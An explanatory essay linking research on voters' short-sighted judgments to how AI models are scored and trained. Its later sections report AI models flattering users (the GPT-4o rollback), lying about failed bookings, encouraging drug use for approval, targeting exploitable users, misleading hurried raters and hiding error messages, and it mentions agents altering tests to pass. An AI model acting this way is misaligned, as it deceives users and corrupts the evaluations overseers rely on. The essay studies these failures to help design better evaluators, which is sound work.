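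Fowler and Montagnes weren't satisfied with the football part of the new test. Most of its data came from the years that had produced the original finding, so a coincidence in those years would still show up. For example, if 1,000 old observations show an effect of 1.6 points by pure luck and 400 new ones show none, the combined data still show an effect of about 1.1 points. Fowler and Montagnes say one should look only at the new elections to find out whether the original result was luck. According to their simulations, the evidence from the replication is consistent with no effect and inconsistent with one as large as the original.

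The two teams then disagreed about which elections were new. The original study covered 1964 to 2006, but it had betting odds, which separate surprising wins from expected ones, only from 1985. Graham and colleagues therefore wanted to count 1980 to 1984 as new for the tests that use odds. Fowler and Montagnes point out that the games and votes from those years had already contributed to the original finding, and that the replication plan had described those years as part of the old sample. They also note that, after seeing the results, Graham and colleagues wanted to give some tests less weight. Graham and colleagues say they had named a preferred approach in advance.

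Fowler and Montagnes are right that only new elections can show whether the football finding was luck. A small effect remains possible, since a decade of elections is not much data. Achen and Bartels cite other studies that support the finding in their reply to Fowler and Hall. Good Authority mentions evidence that wins and losses briefly shift political attitudes.

Sports results seem not to affect votes in Ireland, where one might expect them to matter at least as much. The national championships in Gaelic football and hurling sell about 1.5 million tickets a year in a country of 4.9 million people. The players are amateurs who represent their counties, which mostly match electoral districts. *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* (Müller and Kneafsey, 2021) compared match results in these two sports with candidates' votes in general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections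 from 1942 to 2019. Wins and losses made no systematic difference to the votes for sitting politicians or for candidates from governing parties.

Müller and Kneafsey also used two national surveys, from 2002 and 2007, during which 135 championship matches took place. People interviewed shortly after their county's match rated the prime minister and their own preferred party about the same as those interviewed shortly before it, whatever the score. They suggest that Irish voters may know their local politicians too well to rely on mood, or may be so used to important matches that they recognize where their mood comes from. Under either explanation, sport would not sway voters everywhere.

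### When a disaster is a fair test

Even a firm link between disasters and votes wouldn't prove that voters are irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that a disaster gives voters a chance to learn something about the government. A flood, for example, shows how good a city's flood defenses are, which is hard to judge beforehand.

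Suppose a voter thinks the incumbent is 60% likely to be competent and the challenger 50% likely. Without a flood, the voter learns nothing new and keeps the incumbent. Now suppose there is a flood, and competent governments keep the damage light 80% of the time, while incompetent ones manage it 30% of the time. If the damage is light, the voter's estimate of the incumbent rises to 80%. If it is heavy, the estimate falls to

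$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.7} = 0.30$$

and the voter switches to the challenger. The chance of heavy damage in a flood is 40%, so the flood cuts the incumbent's chance of keeping this vote from 100% to 60%, although the voter never blames anybody for the rain.

The same flood would help an unpopular incumbent. If the voter began with an estimate of 40%, the incumbent would be certain to lose the vote without a flood. With a flood, the damage would be light half the time, which would raise the estimate to 64%, enough to beat the challenger. Researchers could look for this pattern, since rational voters should be hardest on incumbents who were ahead before the disaster, while voters who lash out blindly should punish popular and unpopular incumbents alike.

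Voters can also judge what officials do after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011, *Make It Rain?*) studied county results in elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished governors and presidents for severe weather damage, but they reacted far more strongly to decisions about aid. When a president turned down a governor's request for federal help, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. This difference suggests that voters were judging how each official responded, rather than just looking for somebody to punish.

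The smaller punishment for the damage itself is harder to interpret. Voters may be blindly punishing leaders for bad luck, or they may be inferring that the government prepared badly. Healy and Malhotra's results make the second explanation less convincing, because preparedness won no extra votes even where heavy damage followed.

The same reasoning applies if another team's logging fills the online shop's disk and causes an outage. The logging is bad luck for the coding agent, but a careful agent might have limited how much space the patch's saved pages could take, and the outage shows that this one didn't. A reviewer should mark the patch down for the missing limit, but not for the whole outage.

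### An agent to keep or replace

In real elections, bad luck is usually mixed with information about the incumbent. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, designed games that separate the two. This is probably the voter research most similar to rating an AI agent, because participants knew nothing about the agent they judged except a stream of its results.

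Each participant received tokens worth money from an "allocator" over 16 rounds. Allocators differed in how much they paid on average, and each payment also varied by chance. After the last round, the participant chose whether to keep this allocator or be paid by a new one from then on.

There is a simple best way to decide. Write the payment in round $t$ as $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu$ is what this allocator pays on average and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. If luck varies as much in one round as in another, every round says equally much about $\mu$. The participant should therefore keep the allocator if

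$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16} y_t > m$$

where $m$ is what a new allocator would pay on average. The allocator's record is partly luck, so its future payments will probably be closer to $m$ than its past ones were. That doesn't change the decision, because an allocator with an above-average record still has the better prospects. Huber, Hill and Lenz told participants that all rounds mattered equally, and participants who ignored this could expect to earn less.

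In their first experiment, some participants learned early in the 16 rounds that they would have to choose, and others learned only near the end. Those who learned late showed end bias, giving a token from the late rounds about as much weight as 1.8 tokens from the early ones. This estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could be quite different. Suppose an allocator pays 1,000 tokens less than average in the early rounds and 600 more than average in the late ones. It has paid 400 tokens too little overall, so the participant should replace it. A participant who weights late tokens by 1.8 would count the 600 as 1,080 and keep it.

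Early notice helps, perhaps because people who know they will have to judge keep a rough running total, while people who find out late have to reconstruct one from memory and remember the last rounds best. That would fit Healy and Lenz's finding that end bias disappears when people see the total. It also suggests an easy precaution for anyone who asks people to rate long pieces of work, which is to tell them at the start what they will be rating. Elections differ in that voters always know one is coming, although many may not think about it until the campaign.

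The second experiment added an irrelevant shock, a lottery that could increase participants' tokens, reduce them or leave them unchanged. Participants read in bold type that the lottery had nothing to do with the allocator. Even so, 79% of those who won kept their allocator, compared with 70% of those who neither won nor lost and 66% of those who lost. The lottery was random, so the winners' allocators had been no better on average than the losers'.

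The rational explanation for punishing leaders after disasters doesn't apply here, because a lottery shows nothing about how well an allocator prepared and gives the allocator no chance to respond. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, because the instructions gave participants the information they needed and a 13-point gap between winners and losers remained.

Another possible explanation is that the lottery changed participants' appetite for risk rather than their opinion of the allocator. Replacing an allocator is a gamble, and people who have just lost money may be more willing to gamble in the hope of winning it back. Scoring an agent involves no such gamble, so this effect might not carry over to ratings. Repeating the experiment with participants also scoring their allocator would help separate the two explanations.

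The third experiment tested the effect of rhetoric. When the wording drew participants' attention to recent performance, they gave it more weight relative to the whole record, even though the instructions and payments still favored counting every round equally. Politicians exploit this when they choose which years to talk about. A coding agent could similarly influence its evaluators by dwelling on a good final week when it summarizes its work, even if every sentence in the summary were true.

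### Which biases are well supported

End bias has the strongest support. It appeared in the allocator game and in the experiments by Healy and Lenz and by Hart and Matthews. Lenz worked on two of these three projects, but their methods differ enough that a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The size of the bias is much less certain, and both early notice and a visible total can reduce it. The effect of rhetoric has less evidence, but it fits the other findings, because people who struggle to add up a whole record should be easy to steer toward one part of it.

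The evidence that people blame agents for bad luck is more mixed. The lottery is good evidence that they can, but Hart and Matthews found little sign of it, and studies of real elections have conflicting results. The details of the task may matter. Lottery winnings and allocator payments came in the same tokens and went into the same total, so participants could easily have let one affect their view of the other. A football result has no such connection with a senator's record, which may be why its effect is so hard to establish.

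If that is right, evaluators who see only a combined result are most at risk. A shop owner who looks at monthly sales after an agent redesigns the checkout page can't separate the effect of the new page from that of the holidays. An evaluator whose sports team lost the night before is less likely to blame the agent for the loss.

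## How does a short-sighted evaluator change the behavior it judges?

Agents who depend on an evaluator tend to do what the evaluator notices, even when they know something else would work better. Economists and political scientists have studied this in models of elections and employment. In some of these models, leaders follow public opinion against their own information, and better-informed voters get worse government. AI training differs from both settings, partly because a model can learn to do what scores well without wanting a good score.

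### Choosing agents and motivating them

Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish them for it. Voters can use this power for selection, by keeping good politicians and replacing bad ones, and for sanctioning, by rewarding good performance and punishing bad performance so that politicians of any quality try harder. A voter who notices relief checks but not levees does both badly, because that voter may replace a governor who builds levees and gives the next governor a reason not to build any.

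*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) estimates the size of each effect for US governors limited to two terms. In the model, "good" governors always work hard and "bad" ones do so only if it helps them win again. An estimated 52% of governors are good. The chance of a second term leads 27% of the bad ones to work hard in their first, which raises the share of all governors who work hard in that term by 13 percentage points. Voters are 4.2% better off than under a one-term limit, and about two-thirds of that gain comes from sanctioning. Selection adds less, partly because a bad governor who works hard in the first term looks like a good one, wins again and then stops trying.

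Aruoba and colleagues measure performance by governors' job approval ratings, which they argue reflect voters' welfare more fully than any single policy result. But if voters overlook flood control, the ratings won't reflect it. The study is therefore better evidence that governors work for approval than that working for approval leads them to do what is best for voters.

### Relief or prevention

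The following illustration uses invented numbers, apart from the value of prevention, which is Healy and Malhotra's rough estimate of $15 saved per dollar. An agent has 10 units to divide between relief, worth 1 per unit, and prevention, worth 15 per unit. The evaluator counts the full value of relief but only a share $s$ of the value of prevention. If the agent spends $x$ units on prevention, the score and the true value are

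$$\text{score} = (10 - x) + 15sx, \qquad \text{true value} = (10 - x) + 15x$$

Moving one unit from relief to prevention changes the score by $15s - 1$. When $s$ is below 1/15, that change is negative, so an agent who wants a high score spends everything on relief. The true value is then 10, although 150 was possible.

The damage depends on whether the evaluator's error changes which option scores higher. Suppose an AI can provide ten units of either prevention, worth 15 each, or relief, worth 1 each. An evaluator who ignores 90% of prevention's value still scores it at 1.5 per unit, so the AI learns to choose prevention and produces the full value of 150. If the evaluator ignores 95%, prevention scores only 0.75 per unit, and the AI learns to choose relief, which produces 10.

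Real spending usually has diminishing returns, which makes the change less abrupt. Suppose the first bit of prevention is worth 15 per unit and this falls steadily to zero by the tenth unit. A perfect evaluator would then get a true value of about 75.3, and one who counts half of prevention's value would get almost as much, 75.0. Counting a tenth of it would give 48, and counting less than a fifteenth would again give 10, so only a severely short-sighted evaluator loses most of the achievable value.

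Better selection wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would be selecting on the same score. If $s$ is below 1/15, an agent that chooses prevention anyway scores worse than its rivals and is replaced.

### Following public opinion against one's own information

Voters often have an opinion about which policy is better, and a leader may have good reason to think they are wrong. In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of how a leader seeking re-election responds. They define pandering as choosing the popular policy despite believing that the other one would serve voters better. Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, explains that the choice depends partly on whether voters are likely to see the policy's effects before the election.

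Snyder (2011) describes a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth in which voters keep a leader who made the popular choice unless it turns out to be wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if it turns out to be right. This rule can be sensible in a close race because, if voters hear nothing more before the election, a leader who did what they thought was right looks a little more competent than one who didn't.

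The rule makes it easy to work out when pandering pays. Let $b$ be the leader's confidence that the unpopular policy is better, and let $q$ be the chance that voters learn which policy was right before they vote. The leader's chances of re-election are

$$P(\text{popular}) = 1 - qb, \qquad P(\text{unpopular}) = qb$$

A leader who cares only about re-election makes the unpopular choice when $qb$, the leader's confidence that this choice is better multiplied by the chance that voters learn the truth in time, is more than one half. If the leader is 90% sure, voters must have at least a 56% chance of learning the truth in time. If that chance is below 50%, even complete certainty isn't enough. Leaders who also care about the policy itself would still make the unpopular choice when the chance is somewhat lower.

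Shotts told Chipman that the temptation grows as an election approaches, because a policy's effects are less likely to appear before the vote. It is also strongest in close races. Whichever policy they choose, a leader who is far ahead will win unless it proves wrong, and one who is far behind will win only if it proves right, so both do best by choosing the policy they believe in.

Snyder cites Earl Warren, who faced a difficult re-election campaign as governor of California in 1950. Warren proposed a law requiring state employees to swear they were not Communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university faculty. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. The case is a good example of pandering, but it doesn't show how common pandering is. Canes-Wrone, Herron and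 Shotts also found conditions under which a leader gains by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad, so pandering isn't the only possible distortion.

When a reviewer scores the online shop's patch on the first day, $q$ is close to zero. If the reviewer prefers patch A, which saves copies of pages, the agent gains nothing by offering patch B, no matter how strong the signs are that patch A will fill the disk.

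A critic could raise $q$ by telling the reviewer about problems in advance. Ashworth and Shotts found that informative media usually reduce pandering in this way, but not always. As Snyder explains, a leader may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that journalists will criticize it by mistake. Media that criticize only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes leave the leader freer to choose the good policy. An AI judge that flags anything unfamiliar might similarly discourage a coding agent from using sound but unusual designs.

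### Seeing the action without its result

Experts who want an employer to think they are capable have a similar reason to conform. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models what happens when the employer can see the expert's action, its consequences or both. Seeing the consequences helps the employer, but seeing the action can make the expert ignore useful information.

Prat's numerical example can be told as a story about a fund manager who must decide whether to invest in a company. The company is equally likely to thrive or fail, and the manager is equally likely to be good or bad and doesn't know which. A good manager always recognizes a company that will thrive but can only guess about one that will fail, while a bad manager guesses about both.

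Suppose that clients see every decision and expect managers to follow their own judgment. A manager who turns down a company that then thrives must be bad, since a good manager would have recognized it. A manager who invests in a company that fails looks no worse than before, because even good managers have to guess about those. So a manager who has doubts invests anyway. Once every manager does this, clients learn nothing about who is good, and the decisions are right only half the time.

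If clients see only whether a decision turned out right, managers gain nothing by looking bold. They do best by following their own judgment, which is right 5/8 of the time. Clients also learn something about the manager from each result.

The harm arises only when one choice is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If good managers could also recognize at least three-quarters of the failing companies, they would follow their own judgment even with clients watching. Clients should then watch the decisions as well, because that would help them choose better managers.

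Prat also considers consequences that come too late or never become visible. A health reform's provisions, for example, are public at once, but its effects may take years to develop. An expert who fakes confidence risks exposure only if somebody sees the result, so watching the action does more harm when the result is less likely to be seen. Prat concludes that an action should generally stay secret until its consequences are visible. An evaluator who scores immediately reverses this order by judging the agent's work before seeing any of its results.

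Some evidence from finance supports Prat's model. He cites research from 1992 suggesting that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, although pension fund investors question managers about their strategies and mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so the evidence is weak.

Applying Prat's advice directly to AI would be risky. His expert can be right or wrong but can't fake a result, whereas a coding agent might pass a test by altering the test. Developers need to see what an agent did to catch this.

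### When better voters get worse government

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) show in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that giving voters more information, which may seem like the remedy for pandering, can backfire because politicians adapt to what voters know.

In the main model, a politician is either a moderate, who does exactly what the voter wants, or an extremist, who wants a policy some distance from the voter's preference. The voter's loss is the square of that distance. After the first term, the voter chooses between the incumbent and a challenger, who may also be either type.

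A voter who can see the policy will remove any incumbent who departs from the voter's ideal at all, so a small compromise gains an extremist nothing. The extremist either copies a moderate completely or gives up on re-election and does as they like. A voter who sees only how well life has gone, which also depends on luck, can't be sure whether the incumbent is an extremist or a moderate. Each small step toward the voter's ideal then slightly improves the extremist's chances of re-election, so the extremist compromises.

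Let $p$ be the chance that a politician is a moderate, and $\delta$ the weight that everybody puts on the second term, with $1-\delta$ on the first. An extremist facing an informed voter copies a moderate only if

$$\delta > \frac{1}{5 - 3p}$$

or about 29% when half of all politicians are moderates. Suppose $\delta$ is 10% and the extremist's preferred policy is at distance 1. Under an informed voter, the extremist stays at 1. Under an uninformed voter, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's formulas put the extremist's policy at about 0.91. The informed voter is better at removing extremists, but with so little weight on the second term, that isn't enough to make up for the worse policy in the first. The informed voter's expected loss is 0.475, compared with about 0.41 for the uninformed one.

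More rational voting can backfire too. The first term is over by the time of the election, so a rational voter picks whoever seems likely to do better next. A threat to remove any incumbent with a poor record might have produced a better first term, but the incumbent knows that a rational voter wouldn't carry it out if the challenger looked worse. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that some departure from rational voting would almost always leave voters better off. Even blaming politicians for irrelevant shocks can help, for example when extremists are very extreme and the second term matters little.

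They show that information and rationality never hurt if politicians don't adapt, and they don't recommend ignorance. They argue that evidence of end bias or blind punishment doesn't by itself show that voters are badly governed. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that letting voters see US governors' effort directly would make voters better off by only 0.5%. The gain would be 4.8% if luck also stopped affecting election results.

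Developers can avoid empty threats by setting a scoring rule before training and applying it whatever happens. All-or-nothing scoring could still cause trouble. If a reviewer rejects every patch with a flaw, an agent that can't yet write a flawless patch gets the same score for a nearly sound one as for a terrible one.

### Training without ambition

A politician panders to win office, and Prat's expert conforms to protect a reputation. An AI model can learn similar behavior without any such motive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

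With the usual RLHF penalty for straying from the original model, the best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the original model's probability of taking action $a$, $r(a)$ is the action's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model chooses relief and prevention equally often, and the evaluator counts 5% of prevention's value. Relief scores 1 per unit and prevention 0.75. The trained model chooses relief 92% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.05. A modest scoring error can thus lead the model to choose relief almost every time, without the model ever deciding to please the evaluator.

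The problem is worse in AI training than in elections in one respect. In Aruoba and colleagues' model of elections, about half of governors work hard whatever voters reward, and losing an election doesn't change their character. An AI model might also start with a tendency to choose prevention, but training changes that tendency directly. Selection and sanctioning become almost the same process, because punishing a behavior removes it from the AI model.

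The problem may be milder in AI training than in politics in another respect. A politician can work out in advance that voters overlook levees, but a model that can't predict what its evaluators will like learns only from actions it has tried, so it won't learn a shortcut it never happens to try. This protection weakens as models get better at making such predictions.

### Random errors and shared errors

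A president faces voters once or twice, while a model in training may receive a huge number of scores. Whether this helps depends on whether the evaluators make different mistakes or the same one. If $n$ evaluators rate an output, their average rating is

$$\bar{y} = v + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

where $v$ is the output's true value, $c$ is an error they all share, and $e_i$ is evaluator $i$'s own random error. If individual errors are typically about 2 points, the error in the average of 100 independent ratings is typically about 0.2 points. A shared error of 1 point remains 1 point however many people rate the output.

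A rater in a bad mood after a football defeat poses little threat to training, because most other raters don't support that team. The threat is far greater if none of the raters thinks about what the shop's disk will look like in three months.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted scores broadly support this distinction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained on human preference labels, 25% of which the researchers had randomly corrupted. It stayed competitive with a model trained on clean data, scoring 80.4% on a test where guessing would score about 50%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learned mathematics from rewards that were sometimes reversed. With the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, one model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But random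 errors can still do harm. Another model's training collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although theory predicted only slower learning.

Consistent errors can do more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker passed wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. With "python" as the trigger, training collapsed when the checker always made this mistake. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the model learned almost normally. This makes sense because a wrong answer with the trigger scores as well as a right one if the trigger always works, but only half as well on average if it works half the time. The same logic suggests that a blind spot matters much less if even half the evaluators don't share it, though the exact threshold may not carry over from math checkers to human raters.

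The direction of the error matters too. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) covers models that score their own answers. Errors that depended on the model's own behavior did more harm than independent errors at the same rate, and rewarding bad answers did much more harm than failing to reward good ones. Approving the patch that fills the disk would therefore be worse than rejecting a sound one. Other errors hardly matter, such as a mistaken score for an output that the model never produces, because there is nothing to reinforce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors can even help.

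*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which developers then miss when they check whether raters agree. If all the raters are in a hurry, they may all approve the patch. Such a check could even make things worse by removing the one careful rater who disagreed. In the mathematical account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters as a group favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model will favor agreement even with unlimited data. Training can then amplify that preference.

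### Redesigning the evaluator

Developers can change their evaluators, which gives them a large advantage over people who want to improve elections but cannot screen voters. They can give reviewers the total for a whole period, tell them at the start what they will judge, or hire people with different blind spots. They can also test reviewers on old patches with known results and see how many of the harmful ones they would have approved.

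This makes the problem milder only if developers know what to fix, and the precision of training makes anything they miss more harmful. Luck and party loyalty weaken the incentives that voters create, so a governor gains only a little by neglecting levees. Training on many consistent scores weakens incentives much less. This helps when the evaluator counts the right things, as in the estimate by Aruoba and colleagues that removing luck makes visible effort far more valuable to voters. But when the evaluator overlooks prevention, the same consistency eliminates prevention more completely. The result can also spread further, since a company may give the same trained model to all its customers, while a governor runs one state.

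Developers can be short-sighted evaluators too. If the company behind the coding agent chooses its reviewers' instructions based on how much customers like the next version in its first week, it will prefer instructions that reward patch A.

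## What has happened when AI models were trained on immediate approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the new version flattered users. Its training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In simulated experiments the year before, models trained on users' approval had learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use and theft. Those experiments show that training on approval can cause such behavior. Much of the other evidence shows only that people and AI judges give high scores to pleasing or confident answers, which suggests that training on those scores might cause harm but doesn't prove that it made any particular model worse.

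### The GPT-4o update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came later that week and explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

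Immediate approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it, and the model did well on standard tests. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off but didn't identify flattery as the problem, and none of the pre-launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of rating that had helped cause it.

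The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

This is the best-documented case in a real product, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. But OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account compares the model with one trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

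### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Thumbs-up data can teach a model to flatter only if users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models flatter people and how people respond.

The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points, but its other figures fit only the second reading. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have put them at only 58%. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The community's rate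 was 0% by definition, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The three figures (48, 51 and 47) average about 49.

The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which questions the researchers chose. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict.

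Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or criticized them. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Those whose model flattered them became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

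Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering model more, by 6 to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. They also rated its replies as better, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. That difference is modest, but training can amplify it. Participants gave these ratings right after the conversation, before they could have felt the effects of leaving a friendship unrepaired.

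Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so their study shows what people prefer but not whether that preference made the 11 models flatter them. The study also compared only approving replies with disapproving ones. A tactful, noncommittal reply might have scored as well as an approving one, although the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring that satisfaction by return visits could still reward flattery, because participants who had talked to the flattering model were about 13% more inclined to use it again. However, the experiment recorded their intentions after a single conversation, so the appeal may wear off.

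### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. A second language model played the user and rated the first model's replies. The researchers trained the first model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

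Their booking test resembles scoring a patch before the disk fills. A user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. A real traveler might not discover the lie until the day of the flight, long after rating the conversation.

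In another test, simulated users wanted support for drug use, theft or violence and gave good ratings when they got it. The model had gone through safety training and almost never encouraged these acts at first, but it learned to within a few rounds. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, several times the size of the Llama model.

These results are good evidence that the training caused the behavior, because the researchers could compare each model before and after training and knew exactly which behavior the ratings rewarded. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real product, because the researchers used simulated users designed to reward bad behavior.

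Williams and colleagues therefore also tested what happens when few users are so easy to exploit. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from what it knew about them and behaved properly with everyone else. So a blind spot that few evaluators share can still be a serious problem if the model can tell evaluators apart, because it doesn't have to satisfy the average one. The risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will score its answer.

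Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. On standard measures of flattery and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores didn't change at all.

OpenAI's rollback came about five months after this work. GPT-4o's flattery was much milder than the behavior in the simulations, and there is no sign that it targeted particular users, but it confirmed that real users' ratings can push a model in the wrong direction. Companies still train on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its coding agent.

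### Paid raters in a hurry

In the best-known experiment on raters who aren't users, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and then asked people to check the answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

In the first task, the model read a question about a story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or several thousand words. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

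Training made people approve more of the models' work, although the work was hardly any more often correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and score used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
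| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, evaluators judged 58.5% of its answers wrongly, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators ran. On the story questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the answers were correct, the models became more accurate and people missed their remaining mistakes far less often. This suggests that the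 flawed scores had caused the problem.

However, Wen and colleagues put their evaluators under time pressure only when measuring the results, so the scores used in training didn't come from hurried people. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than training it on human ratings. Those tests stood in for evaluators who write only a few easy tests, so the programming result is partly about gaming automatic tests.

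A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code. The reward models for the story questions were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut off the stories given to the model in training so early that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

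The critics then repaired the setup with the general reward model by supplying the full story and switching to a newer model that could read it. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy barely rose above guessing. The critics reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the programming task had cut off roughly a third of its prompts, and that its tight length limit may have pushed the model toward dense, unreadable code.

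Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is real. They write that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products, and Carroll co-led the experiments with simulated users. But they argue that this experiment is weak evidence about what happens in ordinary RLHF with paid raters, and they seem to be right. Wen and colleagues did show that people can become worse at checking a model's answers after the model is trained, but a developer would normally give the reward model access to the text in question.

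The first author replied to the critics that limiting the information was deliberate, because real evaluators lack information too. The paper doesn't mention this, but the reply has some force where nobody can supply the missing facts. A reviewer who scores the online shop's patch on the first day can't check whether the disk will fill three months later. The flawed setup resembles that case more than the repaired one does, because its scorer couldn't check the truth and could reward only a convincing argument.

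### What training does when the rater sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what to expect from raters with an incomplete view. In their model, a run of the agent's work is a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only some of it, $o(s)$, and forms a belief $B$ about what really happened. The score is the value that the rater expects given that belief:

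$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

An agent trained on immediate approval can gain by changing what the rater sees. Suppose an agent installing software can hide error messages. In this example, with invented numbers, a failed installation is worth −5 because it leaves the system in a mess, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees the error gives a score of −5. A rater who sees no message has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, the score is −1.2, so training favors hiding the error. Training favors showing the error only if the rater puts that chance above 83%.

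Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Some programs print nothing when an installation succeeds. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

They prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever training on such scores leads to a worse agent. The argument is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

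$$\text{average score} = \text{average true value} + E^+ - E^-$$

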